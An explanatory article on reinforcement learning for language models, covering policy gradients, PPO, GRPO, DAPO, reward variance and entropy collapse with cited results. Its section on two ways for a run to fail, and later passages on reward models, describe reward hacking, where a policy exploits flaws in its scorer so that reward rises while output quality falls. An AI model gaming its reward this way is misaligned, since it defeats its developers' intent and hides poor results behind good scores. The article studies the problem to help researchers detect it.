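# Training instability and metric mismatch in reinforcement learning for language models

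## How reinforcement learning trains a language model

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. A language model writes several answers to a prompt, and a scoring function gives each answer a number, called the reward. The training software then updates the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the higher-scoring answers more probable. The model being trained is called the policy, which here means a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

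Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on example answers, and then train it with RL. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the standard recipe when ChatGPT appeared used roughly 10,000 example answers, 100,000 prompts with pairs of answers for people to compare, and another 100,000 prompts for RL. Later recipes have more stages, and the amount of computing used for RL has grown quickly.

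### Why developers use RL at all

Supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce existing text, is simpler to run than RL and usually more stable. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) identifies a weakness in it, which the paper calls exposure bias. During supervised training, the model always predicts the next word of a correct text. In use, it has to continue its own text, and once it makes an error, it is continuing a kind of text it never saw in training, so errors accumulate. A partial fix is to feed the model some of its own words while keeping the human text as the target, but the two soon become misaligned. If the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk", the target for the next word is "walk" again. In RL, the model trains on whole answers that it wrote itself, including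 any mistakes, and the score applies to those answers.

The other difficulty is that the score for a finished text has no gradient for training software to use. A gradient gives, for every weight, the effect of a tiny change on the quantity that the developer wants to improve. But a tiny change to one weight probably leaves the model's most likely sentence the same, or else it switches one word for another and the score jumps. This problem remains even when the scoring function is itself a neural network, with smooth arithmetic inside, because the text it receives is made of discrete choices. RL avoids the problem because it needs only the value of the score, not its derivative.

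### Where the score comes from

Three kinds of scoring function supply nearly all the rewards in this field.

An automatic metric is a program that scores text without a human rater. For example, a translation system's reward can be its BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences the system's output shares with a human translation.

A reward model is a neural network trained on human comparisons to predict which output people prefer. In a summarisation run, it might give one summary of a post a score of 1.3 and another 0.4. In the usual design, which Lambert describes, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first summary depends only on the difference between the two scores. Here it is $1/(1+e^{-(1.3-0.4)})$, or about 71%.

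A verifier is a program that checks whether an output is correct. On a mathematics problem, it can return 1 if the final answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward this way.

### One training step

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 6?" and the reward comes from a verifier. The policy writes four answers. One ends in 102 and scores 1, while the other three are wrong and score 0. The average score is 0.25, so the correct answer did better than expected for this prompt and the wrong ones did slightly worse. An answer's score relative to this expectation is its advantage. The training software then changes the weights a little to make the tokens of the correct answer more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. The policy writes answers to the next prompts, and the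 cycle repeats thousands of times.

Everything rests on the number at the end. If the correct answer contains a pointless detour, its tokens gain probability along with the rest.

A real run differs mostly in scale. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes RL on about 144,000 school and competition questions. The policy sampled 64 answers to each question, a reward model scored them, and the policy was updated once before it sampled again. On questions outside the training set, accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on the easier GSM8K set.

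### A token or a whole answer as the action

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. There are two ways to fit text generation into that scheme.

*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy et al., 2022) treats text generation as a Markov decision process, the standard model of a sequence of choices in which the current state contains everything that matters for what comes next. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far. Each action adds one token to the state, and the episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. This is an unusual Markov decision process because the environment only appends the chosen token and the number of possible actions is very large, about 50,000 for GPT-2.

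The alternative is to treat the whole answer as one action. The prompt is the situation, and the policy chooses one of all possible answers and receives one reward. RL researchers call this one-shot problem a bandit, after the slot machine. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) points out that earlier work on translation systems that learned from user feedback already treated a full translated sentence as one action.

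Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue for the whole-answer view on the ground that the scorer rates only finished answers, so a partial answer has no true reward of its own. The advantage of the token view is that a method could credit only the tokens that helped, if it could estimate how promising an answer is partway through. That estimate requires an additional model, which is hard to train to be accurate at every token when the only score comes at the end.

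Treating the whole answer as one action gives the same basic update as treating each token as an action, as long as every token has the same advantage. This is because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. The updates can differ when a method gives different tokens different advantages or limits the update token by token.

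### The basic gradient and the KL penalty

The oldest of the formulas in use is REINFORCE, which dates from 1992. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the direction in which to move the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights, $J(\theta)$ for the expected reward, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy gives to the answer. $R(x,y)$ is the reward, and $b$ is a baseline, a guess at the typical reward. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over answers sampled from the policy, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to change the weights to make an answer more probable. For each sampled answer, the update moves the weights in that direction if the reward is above the baseline and in the opposite direction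 if it is below, in proportion to the difference. This difference, $R - b$, is the simplest form of the advantage, and an update direction of this type is called a policy gradient.

The expected reward is the sum over all possible answers of each answer's probability times its reward. Changing the weights changes the probabilities but not the reward of a given text. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the expected reward is the average, over answers sampled from the model, of $R$ times the gradient of the answer's log-probability. Because $R$ enters only as a multiplier, any program can compute it. Subtracting the same $b$ from every reward leaves this average unchanged, because the probabilities of all answers add up to one and their gradients therefore add up to zero.

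If a developer maximises a reward model's score and nothing else, the text tends to lose coherence, as Ahmadian and colleagues note. The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before RL began:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,(\ell_\theta - \ell_{\text{ref}})$$

The raw score is $r$, and $\beta$ scales the penalty. The policy gives the answer a probability of $\pi_\theta$ and the reference model gives it $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\ell_\theta$ and $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ are the logarithms of these two probabilities. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference model loses 0.23 from its score. An answer that has become less probable gains a little. The average of $\ell_\theta - \ell_{\text{ref}}$ over the policy's own samples is never negative, and it is the Kullback-Leibler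 (KL) divergence between the two models, which gives the KL penalty its name. Lambert reports that many developers who train reasoning models with verifiers no longer use the penalty.

### PPO and GRPO

Sampling answers is expensive, so developers like to take several update steps on one batch. After the first step, though, the answers come from a slightly older model than the one being updated. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) corrects for this with the importance ratio $\rho_t$, the probability of token $t$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed maximising, on average over tokens,

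$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage of the token, and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer end of that range. They suggested $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

If a token had probability 0.10 at sampling time and its advantage is positive, the objective rewards raising that probability to 0.12 and is flat above that. If the advantage is negative, the objective rewards lowering the probability to 0.08 and is flat below that. Taking the minimum makes the clipping one-sided. If the probability of a token with a positive advantage has fallen to 0.05, the formula uses the unclipped term, so the objective still rewards raising it.

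*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states that clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio further but doesn't bound the ratio itself, so it doesn't limit how far the policy can move. All tokens share the same weights, so an update for one token can move another token's ratio well past its clipping boundary.

Schulman and colleagues first tested clipping on small networks trained for seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2. Without clipping or any other penalty it was −0.39, worse than acting at random. Ahmadian and colleagues repeated the comparison on language models of around 7 billion weights, with reward models as the scorers, and found that removing the clip barely affected learning. The clip had been active less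 than 5% of the time. Plain REINFORCE beat PPO by between 3.2 and 20.3 percentage points in win rate, depending on the model and dataset. They argue that extreme updates are rare because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens. That seems right for short runs on nearly fresh samples, but it is less informative about runs that keep reusing old ones.

PPO has another cost. To estimate advantages it trains a value function, a second network about as large as the policy, which predicts the eventual reward from each point in the text. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to do without it. The policy writes $G$ answers to the same prompt, with rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

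$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of spread). Every token in the answer receives this same number. In the multiplication example the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, which gives the correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. Some software uses the other textbook formula for the standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$, and gets 1.5 and −0.5 from the same four answers. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate. Software also adds a small constant to the denominator, because the spread is zero when all the answers score alike.

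GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective but moves the KL penalty from the reward to a separate term in the loss. In the DeepSeekMath run, clipping had almost no effect because there was only one update per batch. The policy being updated was still the one that generated the answers, so every probability ratio started at 1.

### Two ways for a run to fail

Sometimes the optimiser fails to raise the score. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a translation system with a reward based on BLEU. Its BLEU score rose only from 30.31 to 30.73, a small gain for a procedure that needs a lot of computation. In other runs the score climbs well and then stalls, and some large runs collapse suddenly. The fault in these cases is in the training loop, whether in the sampling, the advantages, the ratios or the software. A developer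 can usually see the problem because the reward curve is flat or falling.

In other runs the score rises and the text gets worse. Ramamurthy and colleagues trained a model to continue film reviews, using a program's rating of how positive the text was as the reward. Without a KL penalty, the reward rose easily, but the continuations became less and less like natural text, as measured by an ordinary language model. The optimiser worked correctly, and the fault lay in the reward. Metric mismatch is the gap between what a score rewards and what people judge to be good. Reward hacking is raising the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. The reward curve looks the same as in a successful run, so to detect the problem someone has to read the outputs or score them by a measure not used in training.

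The distinction between training instability and metric mismatch matters because a single run can have both. A policy's reward may rise for a while because the policy exploits a flaw in its reward model, and training may then collapse for a purely numerical reason. If the developer fixes only the numerical fault, training becomes stable, but the policy exploits the flaw for longer.

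## Why the gradient estimate is noisy

The true policy gradient is an average over every answer the model could write. A training run estimates that average from a few samples, often 8 or 16 per prompt. Choshen and colleagues note that the REINFORCE estimate is unbiased, so estimates from many separate batches would average out to the true gradient. But the estimate from a single batch can be many times too large or point the wrong way, and each weight update uses only one batch.

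### Two answers and one weight

Suppose a policy can give only two answers to a prompt, A with a reward of 10 and B with a reward of 9. The policy has one weight, a logit $\theta$, which sets the probability of A to $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$ the two answers are equally likely. The expected reward is $10p + 9(1-p)$, and its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p) = 0.25$, so the correct update is a small increase in $\theta$.

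The estimate from one sampled answer is its reward times the derivative of its log-probability. That derivative is $1-p = 0.5$ for A and $-p = -0.5$ for B, so a sample of A gives an estimate of 5 and a sample of B gives −4.5. The mean is 0.25, which is the true gradient, but each estimate is about twenty times too large in magnitude and half of them have the wrong sign. Their standard deviation is 4.75, so the standard error of an average over $n$ samples is $4.75/\sqrt{n}$. It takes 361 samples to bring that error down to the size of the gradient.

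The noise comes from the part of the reward that the two answers share. Because both scores are high, each update raises the probability of whichever answer the policy sampled, and these changes cancel only if A and B are sampled about equally often. Subtracting a baseline of 9.5 removes the shared part. A then gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and B gives $-0.5 \times -0.5 = 0.25$, so one sample is enough to estimate the gradient.

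In symbols, the mean stays the same because, for any baseline $b$ that doesn't depend on the sampled answer,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The baseline does change the variance. If $g$ is the derivative of the log-probability with respect to one weight, the variance of the estimate is $\mathbb{E}[(R-b)^2g^2] - (\mathbb{E}[Rg])^2$. Only the first term contains $b$, and it is smallest at $b = \mathbb{E}[g^2R]/\mathbb{E}[g^2]$, the average reward weighted by $g^2$. Developers normally use the plain average reward, which is close to this value when $g^2$ is only weakly correlated with the reward. A poor baseline can increase the variance. With $b = 20$, the two estimates in the example become −5 and 5.5, which still average 0.25 but have a standard deviation of 5.25.

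With billions of weights and a vast number of possible answers, the gradient estimate remains noisy even with the best baseline. A baseline also provides no information about answers that the policy never sampled. If a better answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a group of 16 samples will miss it about 98% of the time. Choshen and colleagues simulated a model choosing one token from a vocabulary of 30,715. The best token had a reward of 2, the ten initially most likely tokens had a reward of 1, and the rest had a reward of 0. REINFORCE made the best token the most probable within 100,000 steps only when that token started in second place. When it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose in a million steps. Results like this have led researchers to suspect that a large vocabulary is itself part of the problem.

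### One score for every token

Suppose a model writes a 1,000-token solution, makes a sign error at token 600 and reaches the wrong answer. The verifier returns 0, and under GRPO every token gets the same negative advantage, including the 599 before the error. The credit assignment problem is working out which parts of an answer led to its score.

Over many samples, the increases and decreases in the probability of a stock phrase such as "let x be" cancel, because the phrase occurs about equally often in right and wrong solutions. In a single batch they don't cancel, so every token that had no influence on the result adds some noise to the update, and longer answers contain more such tokens.

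PPO's value function, also called a critic, is the most direct remedy. If $V(s_t)$ is its prediction from the prompt and the text so far, $s_t$, the usual way to compute advantages is Generalized Advantage Estimation, which without discounting is

$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, which is zero until the last token. If the critic predicts 0.7 before the sign error and 0.2 after it, $\delta$ is −0.5 at that token and near zero at its neighbours. With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is this one-step change, so any error in the critic's predictions directly affects the update. With $\lambda = 1$, the sum simplifies to the final reward minus $V(s_t)$. The critic then serves only as a baseline, and more of the sampling noise remains.

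According to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025), developers of language models prefer methods that compare several answers to the same prompt because of the computation a critic requires. In REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the others. The gradient estimate stays unbiased because an answer's own reward never enters its baseline.

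GRPO subtracts the average reward of the whole group, including the answer's own reward. This is harmless because it only scales the advantages. With $G$ answers, the reward minus the group average equals $(G-1)/G$ times the RLOO advantage, so with eight answers every advantage is seven eighths of its RLOO value. The main difference is that GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. The table shows both methods on eight answers to one prompt, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

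| Correct answers out of 8 | RLOO, correct | RLOO, wrong | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +1.00 | −0.14 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +0.57 | −0.57 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.14 | −1.00 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

Neither method improves credit assignment. They save the cost of the critic and accept that noise.

### When all the answers score alike

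If all eight answers are wrong or all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. This is the extreme case of low reward variance, which means that the policy's likely outputs for a prompt all get about the same reward. Reward variance is easy to confuse with the variance of the gradient estimate, but a run needs plenty of reward variance and as little gradient variance as possible.

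More sampling doesn't cure low reward variance, because the true gradient is itself close to zero. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved the bound

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \le 6\,L\,K(x)\,\sigma(x)^{2/3}$$

where $V(x)$ is now the expected reward for prompt $x$, $L$ is the output length, $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation of the reward, and $K(x)$ measures how strongly the model's raw token scores respond to a change in the weights. If $\sigma$ falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100. The gradient is an average of $R - V$ times the gradient of the log-probability, so when every likely answer scores close to $V$, every term that counts is tiny. It makes no difference whether $V$ is high or low. A model that fails a task in the same way every time has almost no gradient to learn from.

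Razin and colleagues tested the small models GPT-2 and T5-base on GRUE, a 2022 benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, and found that three of the datasets had many prompts with a low reward and almost no spread in reward. On NarrativeQA, where the model has to answer questions about a passage, the model often just continued the passage before RL training. RL changed the reward on these low-spread prompts less than on others. The correlation between a prompt's initial spread and the change in its reward was 0.48 under RL and 0.05 under supervised training on the same dataset.

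Experiments by Razin and colleagues give good evidence that low reward variance slows learning by itself. Poor exploration could also slow learning, since a language model has so many possible outputs that good ones may never be sampled. To rule this out, they built classification tasks with so few labels that they could compute the gradient exactly. They first trained each network to spread its guesses over several random labels per example. They then rewarded a single label, which for some examples was not among those the network had learned to guess. RL made little progress on those examples even with exact gradients, while supervised training solved them quickly.

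On NarrativeQA, default RL reached a training reward of 0.101, and every run with a higher learning rate, a higher sampling temperature or a bonus for varied output did worse. A larger learning rate scales up the gradients of the whole batch, so prompts with almost no gradient still contribute almost nothing compared with the others. Supervised training before RL raised the reward to 0.537. Using just 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the supervised steps gave 96% of the reward. The models were small by today's standards, and none of the rewards came from human feedback.

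### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it puts in the right order. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A model that scores three summaries 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 is as accurate as one that scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, but it gives the policy a much weaker signal to learn from.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that as the reward variance shrinks, the time RL needs to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. They also showed, for a simplified policy with a separate weight for every possible output, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost wholly inaccurate one. The inaccurate model in the proof gives one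 good output a very high score and ranks nearly everything else wrongly.

They tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-weight language model. A strong existing reward model stood in for human judgement, and they trained five weaker reward models on its labels. They made a sixth by squeezing the stand-in's scores together without changing their order, and put all the scores on a common scale. The sixth model was 100% accurate and had a reward variance of 0.111. The five trained ones correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs and had variances between 0.314 and 0.630. The perfectly accurate model raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), training on one of the five even worked better than training directly on the stand-in.

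After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was higher than with either alone, at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward functions, one of them designed to illustrate the argument, so the negative correlation for accuracy may not hold in general. Accuracy also matters more as training goes on. Longer runs on the trained reward models showed reward hacking, in which the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

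Reward variance also depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the most effective reward model differed from one language model to the next. A leaderboard that ranks reward models without reference to a policy can't show this.

### Filling the batch with mixed results

When a verifier scores the answers, more prompts provide no gradient as the policy improves, because more of them get only correct answers. The gradient is then estimated from fewer prompts, which makes the estimate noisier. To reduce this noise, *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, proposes dynamic sampling. This method keeps drawing prompts and discards those whose answers are all correct or all wrong, until the batch is filled with prompts that have both correct and wrong answers.

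The DAPO team trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, using 512 prompts per batch and 16 answers per prompt. They added their changes to GRPO one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition. Plain GRPO reached 30%. Leaving truncated answers out of the update raised accuracy to 36%. Adding a higher upper clipping limit then raised it to 38%, a graded penalty for overlong answers to 41%, equal weight for every token to 42%, and dynamic sampling to 50%. DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same base model with twice as many training steps.

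The changes for long answers are meant to reduce noise in the reward. An answer cut off at the length limit has no final result, so it normally gets the penalty for a wrong answer, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point. The graded penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to −1 at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5.

Dynamic sampling produced the largest gain, but it was added last, and *DAPO* doesn't report how much it would add to the final score on its own. In a separate comparison, a run with dynamic sampling reached the same accuracy sooner than a run without it, which suggests that much of the benefit is faster training. Each score averages 32 evaluations of one trained model, so the variation between repeated training runs is unknown.

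*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that generating answers and then discarding them takes computing time. The DAPO team argues that the extra sampling need not slow training, because a few very long answers determine how long a synchronised batch takes. More fundamentally, filtering can't create a gradient where there is none. Dynamic sampling drops the prompts that the model always fails, so the model learns nothing from them until training on other prompts changes its answers. A little supervised training, as in the NarrativeQA runs, can help the model start to succeed on such prompts.

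Equalising rewards doesn't equalise gradients. Wu, Samanta and colleagues found that some tasks produce much larger gradients than others, and that advantages don't explain the difference (*Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, 2025).

### Dividing by length and by spread

GRPO averages the update over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so dividing by length makes the update differ from the true gradient. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.38, each token is weighted by −0.0038 in a 100-token answer and by −0.00038 in a 1,000-token answer. The policy therefore learns to avoid short wrong answers faster than long ones. The same division favours short answers among correct ones.

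Liu and colleagues argue that this bias partly explains why the answers of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero grew steadily longer during training, which many people took as a sign of deeper reasoning. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports Liu and colleagues' explanation with a comparison of two simpler training methods. Training on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than training on only correct ones. Liu and colleagues also found division by length in several popular open-source versions of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They guess that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where the division does no harm because every sequence has the same length.

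Dividing advantages by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. The division doubles the advantages when four of eight answers are correct, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5, and triples them when one or seven are correct. Questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong therefore count for more than they would in the gradient of the average reward. Whether that is a fault depends on what the developer wants. Extra weight on a rare success may be useful, and *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) amplifies advantages according to difficulty, in addition to using dynamic sampling.

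Liu and colleagues' remedy, Dr. GRPO, leaves out both divisions. With this change, wrong answers stopped growing longer during training, and accuracy held up. They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model to 43.3% on AIME 2024 in 27 hours on eight GPUs. They claim that Dr. GRPO uses fewer tokens than GRPO, not that it is more accurate.

*DAPO* keeps the standard deviation but weights every token in a group equally. That added only one percentage point, though the paper reports steadier training and a healthier growth in length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) offers an explanation for the instability. Dividing by length made training unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose answers to the same prompt vary widely in length, but not on a model of similar size whose answers vary less. When lengths differ a lot, the weights do too, so a few short answers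 can dominate an update.

### Screening out harmful updates

Developers often handle a noisy gradient by taking small steps and averaging over large batches, which requires generating a lot of text. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Melo, Abate and Gal, 2025) instead introduces Curvature-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), a method that predicts which tokens would cause a harmful update and leaves them out.

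A large step can overshoot if the gradient changes along the way. For a step $\Delta$, a better prediction of the new expected reward is

$$J(\theta + \Delta) \approx J(\theta) + \nabla J^\top \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives, which describe the curvature. CAPO estimates this predicted change in reward. It also estimates how far the step would move the policy, measured by the KL divergence between the policy before and after. Doing this for all the weights of a large model is out of the question, so the calculation covers only the last layer, and within it only the tokens that the policy had a real chance of sampling. For each token in the batch, CAPO works out the step that this token alone would cause. If either estimate falls outside preset limits, the token drops out, and the rest go into an ordinary GRPO update.

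Melo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems from the MATH set, with five random seeds per method. They used a cautious setting, with a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ and batches of 1,152 answers, and an aggressive one, with a learning rate five times higher and batches of 96. All methods learned faster per answer in the aggressive setting, but GRPO, Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE then collapsed to well below the original model's accuracy. CAPO stayed stable, and it needed 30 times fewer answers than cautious GRPO on MATH and 9 times fewer on a set of eight other tests. It rejected about 8% of tokens at the peak, early in training, and under 2% later. It took less than 3% of each step's time.

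The standard safeguards did worse. When each batch was reused two or five times, PPO's usual clipping range of 0.2 did not prevent the collapse, and tighter ranges prevented it but reduced accuracy. A KL penalty helped only when it was strong enough to also hold back learning.

The factor of 30 compares CAPO in the aggressive setting with GRPO in the cautious one, so much of the reduction comes from the smaller batches and larger steps. CAPO's contribution is to keep training stable under those conditions. The reduction in time is smaller, from roughly a day per run to about four hours.

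Melo and colleagues also prove that the reward can't fall from one update to the next, but the proof doesn't cover the method they ran. It assumes that the curvature is exact and that the method accepts only updates with a sufficiently positive predicted gain. In the experiments, they used the last-layer approximation and accepted tokens with a small predicted loss. The evidence for their method therefore comes from experiments on one base model, with 100 update steps per run. They had to tune the limits by hand, and the best values differed by factors of ten or more when they added the same screening to Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE.

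## How outputs lose variety and learning stops

A policy trains on answers it samples itself, so most of its training examples are answers that were already likely. If one of them has a positive advantage, the update makes it more probable, and the next batch contains more answers like it. Probabilities add up to one, so other answers become less probable, including good ones the policy has not sampled yet. An answer that started at 1 in 100 may drop to 1 in 1,000 before the policy has sampled it often enough to learn from it. Eventually the policy writes nearly the same answer every time, so all the rewards for a prompt are equal and every advantage is zero.

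Researchers track this process with entropy, which for one token position is

$$H = -\sum_{v} \pi(v)\,\log \pi(v)$$

summed over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 have an entropy of 0.50. If training raises the likelier one to 0.85, entropy falls to 0.42. If it raises the other one to 0.25, entropy rises to 0.56. So learning doesn't have to reduce variety, but it does so whenever the tokens it favours are mostly the likely ones.

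### The peakiness dispute in machine translation

Choshen and colleagues suspected that RL improves translation mainly by making distributions peakier, meaning that a few tokens hold more of the probability. In their simulation with 30,715 tokens, the best token rarely rose unless it started near the top. Entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001 in 100,000 steps, which left the policy almost deterministic.

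They then removed all information from the reward by giving every token a reward of 1. They made a single REINFORCE update to each of 10,000 next-token distributions from a pretrained translation model, and the average entropy still fell from 2.9 to 2.85. A policy with one logit and two tokens, A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, shows how this can happen. Sampling A pushes the logit towards A by 0.1, and sampling B pushes it towards B by 0.9. The pushes cancel on average, but nine out of ten updates favour A. A translation run rarely samples the same context more than a few times, so most contexts get only the small pushes towards the likely token.

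Choshen and colleagues' German-English translation run raised BLEU by only 0.42 points, to 30.73, and lowered entropy from 3.45 to 2.82. When they repeated the run with a constant reward of 1, BLEU reached 30.72, so the reward seemed to have contributed almost nothing. The simulation suggests this was because the right token was not among the pretrained model's top three in about half of the contexts where its first choice was wrong, and RL rarely promotes tokens ranked that low.

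Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, separated two situations that the earlier experiments had not. In the first, the model had already trained on the dataset of translated talks that they used for RL. Plain policy gradients raised BLEU only slightly, from 34.12 to 34.24, and a constant reward gave 34.13. In the second, they pretrained the model on a different dataset, so it had more to learn from the talks. The table shows the results for this second case, with peakiness measured by the relative increase in the top token's probability.

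| Reward during RL | Increase in top token's probability | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | – | 20.35 |
| Constant | 115% | 20.35 |
| BLEU | 89% | 22.62 |
| BLEU, rescaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5 | 88% | 23.50 |
| BLEU minus the average past reward | 95% | 24.53 |
| BLEU, comparing five samples per sentence | 104% | 27.08 |

The constant reward produced the most peaked distributions and no improvement in BLEU. The informative rewards all helped, and helped more when some rewards could be negative, because the policy could then move away from bad translations as well as towards good ones.

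Exploration had mixed effects when Kiegeland and Kreutzer varied the sampling temperature, which flattens the distribution when it is above 1 and sharpens it when it is below. Higher temperatures made the samples more varied but also produced more bad ones. On familiar data, a temperature of 1.2 limited peakiness, moved more of the correct tokens out of the lowest ranks and left BLEU about the same. On unfamiliar data, the same temperature gave 21.58 BLEU, compared with 23.82 at 0.8.

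Their results refute the general claim that RL gains in translation come from peakiness. Choshen and colleagues were probably right about their own run, in which the model had little left to learn from data it already knew. Peakiness appeared in every RL run in both papers.

### Entropy and reward in reasoning models

The question returned with reasoning models, where runs are longer and gains much larger. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, applied three RL methods to eleven open models without a KL penalty. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain. One curve described the runs well:

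$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here $R$ is the score on test problems, $H$ is the policy's average entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Entropy can't go below zero, so the formula predicts a maximum score of $b - a$. Cui and colleagues conclude that the policy gains performance by losing entropy, and stops improving when it has none left.

They also derive what makes entropy fall. For a small update,

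$$\Delta H \approx -\operatorname{Cov}\big(\log \pi(v),\ \Delta z(v)\big)$$

where $\Delta z(v)$ is the change in the token's logit, which in policy-gradient methods is proportional to its advantage. The covariance is positive when likely tokens tend to have high advantages. It stayed mostly positive throughout training, presumably because a competent model's likely tokens are usually good ones. A rare token with a high advantage has the opposite effect and raises entropy.

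Low entropy can also stop learning directly. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a result that the policy's entropy limits the size of its gradient, much as reward variance does. When a policy always writes the same thing, training has no differing outputs to compare.

The formula fits runs without entropy control, so it can't show what controlling entropy would do. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and a bonus that held entropy near its level before training. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of the run without the bonus, which had improved quickly and then levelled off. If accuracy could rise only as entropy fell, the run with the bonus should not have improved.

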